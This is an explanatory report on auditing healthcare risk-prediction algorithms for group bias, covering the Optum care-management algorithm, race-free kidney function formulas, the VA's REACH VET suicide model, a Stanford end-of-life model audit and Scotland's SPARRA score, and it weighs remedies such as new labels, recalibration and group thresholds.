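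### What the manufacturer did

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer. The manufacturer repeated the test on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. In those data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

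The audit clearly caused this work, but the 84% figure comes from a test on existing data. Obermeyer and colleagues described releasing an improved algorithm as a goal for a future round of development, and nobody had yet enrolled a patient because of it.

Government Technology identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group, and reports that New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to the company on 25 October 2019. They told it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate by race, or to stop using it. The outcome of this demand is unclear.

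Optum, the UnitedHealth business that sells the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusions "misleading", Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company said cost was only one of many things for a health system to consider, and that a doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The audit had already tested this defence by looking at who entered the programme.

| How patients enter the programme | Black share |
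| --- | --- |
| Doctors' actual decisions | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Choice of the sickest, by predicted conditions, among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Choice of the sickest, by predicted conditions, among all patients | 29.2% |

The doctors enrolled slightly more Black patients than random selection would have, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their judgment therefore did little to correct the algorithm at this hospital.

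In February 2024, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today" (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). The testimony describes a family of algorithms that predict cost but does not name a product, so it does not show whether Impact Pro had changed. Obermeyer also said that letters from two senators to major insurers had "a great impact", but did not say what the insurers did.

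### Kidney function without race

Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, the standard US formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 16% in the most recent version, which made their kidneys appear healthier. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 19 would have had an adjusted estimate of 22, and so could not yet have started to accumulate waiting time.

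In 2021, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race. The national transplant network later barred hospitals from using the old race multiplier for its waiting list. From January 2023, it also required them to identify Black candidates whom the multiplier had delayed and correct their waiting time. By spring 2024, more than 14,000 candidates had gained an average of about two years of waiting-time credit, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which manages the list.

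Unlike the care-management work, this revision reached identifiable patients and made up for part of an earlier delay. The problem was also easier to find, because anyone could read the multiplier in the formula. Although some patients gained waiting time, the new formula still tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others, so a subgroup audit would still find a gap. Donated kidneys are also scarce, so moving some candidates up the list moves others down.

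### REACH VET and women veterans

REACH VET is a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) programme to identify patients at high risk of suicide. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by McCarthy, a VA official, describes the process. Every month, a model ranks the patients at each VA facility by risk and identifies the top 0.1%. A coordinator tells each patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the patient. The VA treats about 6 million people a year, so the model would select roughly 6,000 each month.

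The VA's suicide prevention programme started nationally in 2017. Its first model used 61 predictors, which the VA chose from a longer list using a statistical method that drops variables that add little to the overall prediction. An investigation by the Fuller Project, a news organisation that reports on women, found that the model favoured White men and ignored sexual violence (*VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help*, The Markup, May 2024). The model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy organisation, also criticised the model for leaving out military sexual trauma, as The War Horse's *As more women veterans die by suicide, VA lacks support* reports.

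Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that officials had considered military sexual trauma but left it out because it was not among the strongest predictors. That statistical reason is plausible, but it does not resolve the criticism, because most VA patients are men and a selection method that rewards overall accuracy can drop a variable that matters mainly for women.

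A study of 5,059,526 VA patients aged 50 or over, summarised by I.M. Matters (2025), gives some idea of what the model was missing.

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive screen for military sexual trauma | 15.7% | 1.3% |
| Suicide attempt by age 90, with trauma | 8.7% | 18.7% |
| Suicide attempt by age 90, without trauma | 2.9% | 6.3% |

Trauma goes with about three times the risk of an attempt in both sexes. Because women made up only 6.1% of these patients, the percentages correspond to about 48,000 women and 62,000 men. Adding the variable would therefore raise the scores of many men too, although women would make up a far larger share of those affected than of patients in general. (The figures are for attempts, while the VA built the original model to predict deaths.)

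In October 2024, the VA was adding military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence to the model to better account for women's experiences (Government Executive, *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024). Both are among the new risk factors in REACH VET 2.0 (Government Executive, 2025), which was introduced in June 2025, according to McCarthy. The criticism probably influenced the choice of these two factors, but it is less clear that it caused the whole revision, which went much further. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model built with 650 predictors on data from more than 7 million veterans.

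The critics had examined the model's inputs, which cannot show how well it works for women. Men have a higher risk of suicide, so a model that gave them higher scores could still be calibrated for both sexes. A subgroup audit would compare the model's calibration in women and men, and the share of suicides in each group that it had flagged beforehand.

McCarthy does not report either comparison. According to the slides, the original programme was followed by fewer missed appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts, with no significant effect on deaths. These results combine both sexes and concern the old model, so they do not show whether version 2.0 helps women more. That question matters because Congress is now pressing the VA to use the system more widely.

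### The Stanford audit

In 2021 and 2022, a team at Stanford audited Epic's End of Life Index and Stanford's own model, both of which predict death within about a year. One department already used the Stanford model. The hospital wanted to use the two models to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about what care someone would want near the end of life.

The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year (two years in primary care) and counted "no" as a death, because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. The audit therefore measured the model's agreement with clinicians, not its accuracy in predicting deaths.

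| Setting and model | Assessments | Clinician would not be surprised | Share flagged | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 68 | 9% | 37% |
| Cancer wards, Epic | 150 | 105 | 21% | 27% |
| Cancer wards, Stanford | 114 | 79 | 75% | 89% |
| General medical wards, Epic | 305 | 133 | 11% | 20% |
| General medical wards, Stanford | 225 | 99 | 38% | 69% |

Neither model's performance differed by sex. The clearest gap by ethnicity was on the cancer wards, among Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other". Of the 22 such patients whom clinicians considered at risk, Epic's model flagged 2, and none of the 13 men. Performance also differed greatly by age in primary care, where sensitivity was 7% for patients in their seventies.

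The ethnic gap is worth following up, but it is weak evidence on its own. The 95% interval for a sensitivity of 2 out of 22 is 3% to 28%, which just includes the model's overall sensitivity of 27%. The team also compared many groups, and some patients appeared more than once. The gap may exist because the model underestimated these patients' risk or because clinicians overestimated it. The team thought the first explanation was more likely, since clinicians had judged similar shares of Hispanic and other patients to be at risk, but it could not be certain.

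On the wards, the team also had to exclude about a quarter of the clinicians' answers from its analysis of Epic's model and about 45% from its analysis of Stanford's, mostly because it could not match them to a prediction. Clinicians could see the Stanford model's flag, and one cancer doctor sometimes looked at it before answering, which would make the model seem better than it was.

The audit took 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months. Preparing and analysing the data took 48 of those hours. Asking clinicians for answers and rewarding them with chocolate took another 48. The team estimated that repeating the audit would take 75 hours.

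Ten decision makers then saw the results. All ten said that performance by subgroup would affect whether they used a model, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to making such audits routine. But all ten had also worked on the audit, and the team did not report that anyone adjusted, restricted or switched off either model as a result.

### SPARRA

Public Health Scotland calculates the SPARRA score every month for about 80% of the Scottish population. The score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year, and family doctors use it to decide who might need care in advance. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission*, audited the version in use since 2012 using the records of about 4.3 million people, comparing groups by age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity and place of residence.

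The score was well calibrated in essentially every group, but error rates differed. The auditors defined the false negative rate as the share of people below a threshold who were later admitted or died, not the share of events missed. This rate was higher in people over 65 than in those under 25, and higher in urban than in rural residents. Some of these differences were small, with a gap of at most about one percentage point between urban and rural residents.

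The comparison by ethnicity is doubtful because 22% of people in the data are recorded as non-white, about three times the share in Scotland's 2022 census, and a further 11.5% have no ethnicity recorded.

Thoma and colleagues also examined the admissions the score failed to predict. Among people who scored below 10% but were admitted or died, accidents and other external causes were over-represented, especially in men. A record of past illness is of little use for predicting events such as car crashes, so part of the gap between groups reflects differences in why their members go to hospital.

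The auditors concluded that the differences did not indicate a fault in the score and advised against changing the score to remove them. They built an interactive website where doctors and the public can look up the results. They did not examine how doctors used the score, so they could not recommend changes to care.

This conclusion depends on the label. The US care-management algorithm was also well calibrated for the outcome it predicted, and researchers found the problem only when they compared patients' health. Emergency admission also records care received. If islanders with a given illness are less likely to reach a hospital, for example, SPARRA would correctly predict fewer admissions for them and understate their need. Comparing how ill patients with the same score are in different places would test this.

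### Responses to a gap

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New label | The outcome records care or cost instead of need | Requires retraining, usually by the vendor |
| New inputs | The model lacks information that matters more for one group | May not improve performance in that group |
| Recalibration | The same score means different risks in different groups | Does not improve the ranking of patients within a group |
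| Group thresholds | The score understates one group's risk and nobody can correct the score itself | Can treat patients with equal risk differently |
| Restricted use | The model fails in a group that staff can easily identify | That group also loses the model's correct warnings |
| Withdrawal | The model does more harm than good | Everyone loses the correct warnings |

Recalibration is the simplest repair, but it is unreliable for small groups. If the scores in group B of the hypothetical hospital add up to 16 expected events and 20 occurred, the obvious correction is to multiply the scores by 1.25. But with only 20 events, the right factor could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 1.9, so the correction might make the scores worse.

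Using a different threshold for each group is the most disputed response. In the earlier example where every predicted risk was correct, sensitivity was 60% in group A and 40% in group B. To equalise them, the hospital could flag a third of group B's unflagged patients, who all have a 10% risk. The 300 extra flags would catch 30 more events and add 270 false alarms, while 800 patients in group A with the same 10% risk would get no flag.

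Thoma and colleagues also prefer a single threshold for everyone when the score is calibrated. Forcing error rates to be equal across patient groups makes the score worse at predicting admissions overall, and they see no obvious benefit to the population.

Setting thresholds by race has practical problems besides the legal risk. The system needs each patient's race when it makes the prediction, and the record may be missing or wrong. Someone also has to decide which threshold applies to a patient whose parents are of different races.

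The objection that separate thresholds treat patients at equal risk differently fails when the score is wrong for one group. If a score of 10% means a true risk of 15% in group B, a single threshold already treats patients at equal risk differently, and a lower threshold for group B would correct this. The same applies if the label the model was trained to predict understates group B's need. Recalibrating the model or retraining it on a new label is still better where the hospital can get that done, because it also corrects the score clinicians see.

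### Why so few cases are public

Mark Sendak, a data scientist at Duke University's health system, told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs that looking for bias is expensive and that hospitals and developers have little incentive to do it. Paige Nong, who also analysed the national hospital survey, interviewed data officials at 13 academic medical centres. Only four said they considered racial equity when developing or vetting models. Nong found that considering equity depended on whether a particular leader happened to care about the issue. The sample is small, but these centres have more resources than most.

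Cases in which a hospital holds back a model are especially hard to find, including for 2025 and 2026. At Duke, a problem came up before release, while Sendak's team was building a model to detect sepsis in children. After every change, the team tested whether the model worked equally well across races and ethnicities. In autumn 2022, a colleague, Ganga Moorthy, reported that doctors took longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children who turned out to have sepsis than for White children.

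The team's definition of sepsis relied partly on those tests. If a child's tests came two hours late, the data would show sepsis starting two hours later than it did, and the model could learn that Hispanic children develop it more slowly. The team's checks by ethnicity had missed this possibility because they used the same sepsis labels. Moorthy found it by studying how doctors worked.

Most audit outcomes probably go unpublished. A hospital that finds no gap has little to report, and one that drops a product before launch has no reason to write a paper about it. Vendors may fix a fault in a routine update without saying that an audit found it. A hospital that finds a gap but keeps the model has the strongest reason not to publish, because a paper could help someone sue. The published cases therefore cannot show how often audits lead to change, and they may leave out both the easiest fixes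 and the worst failures.
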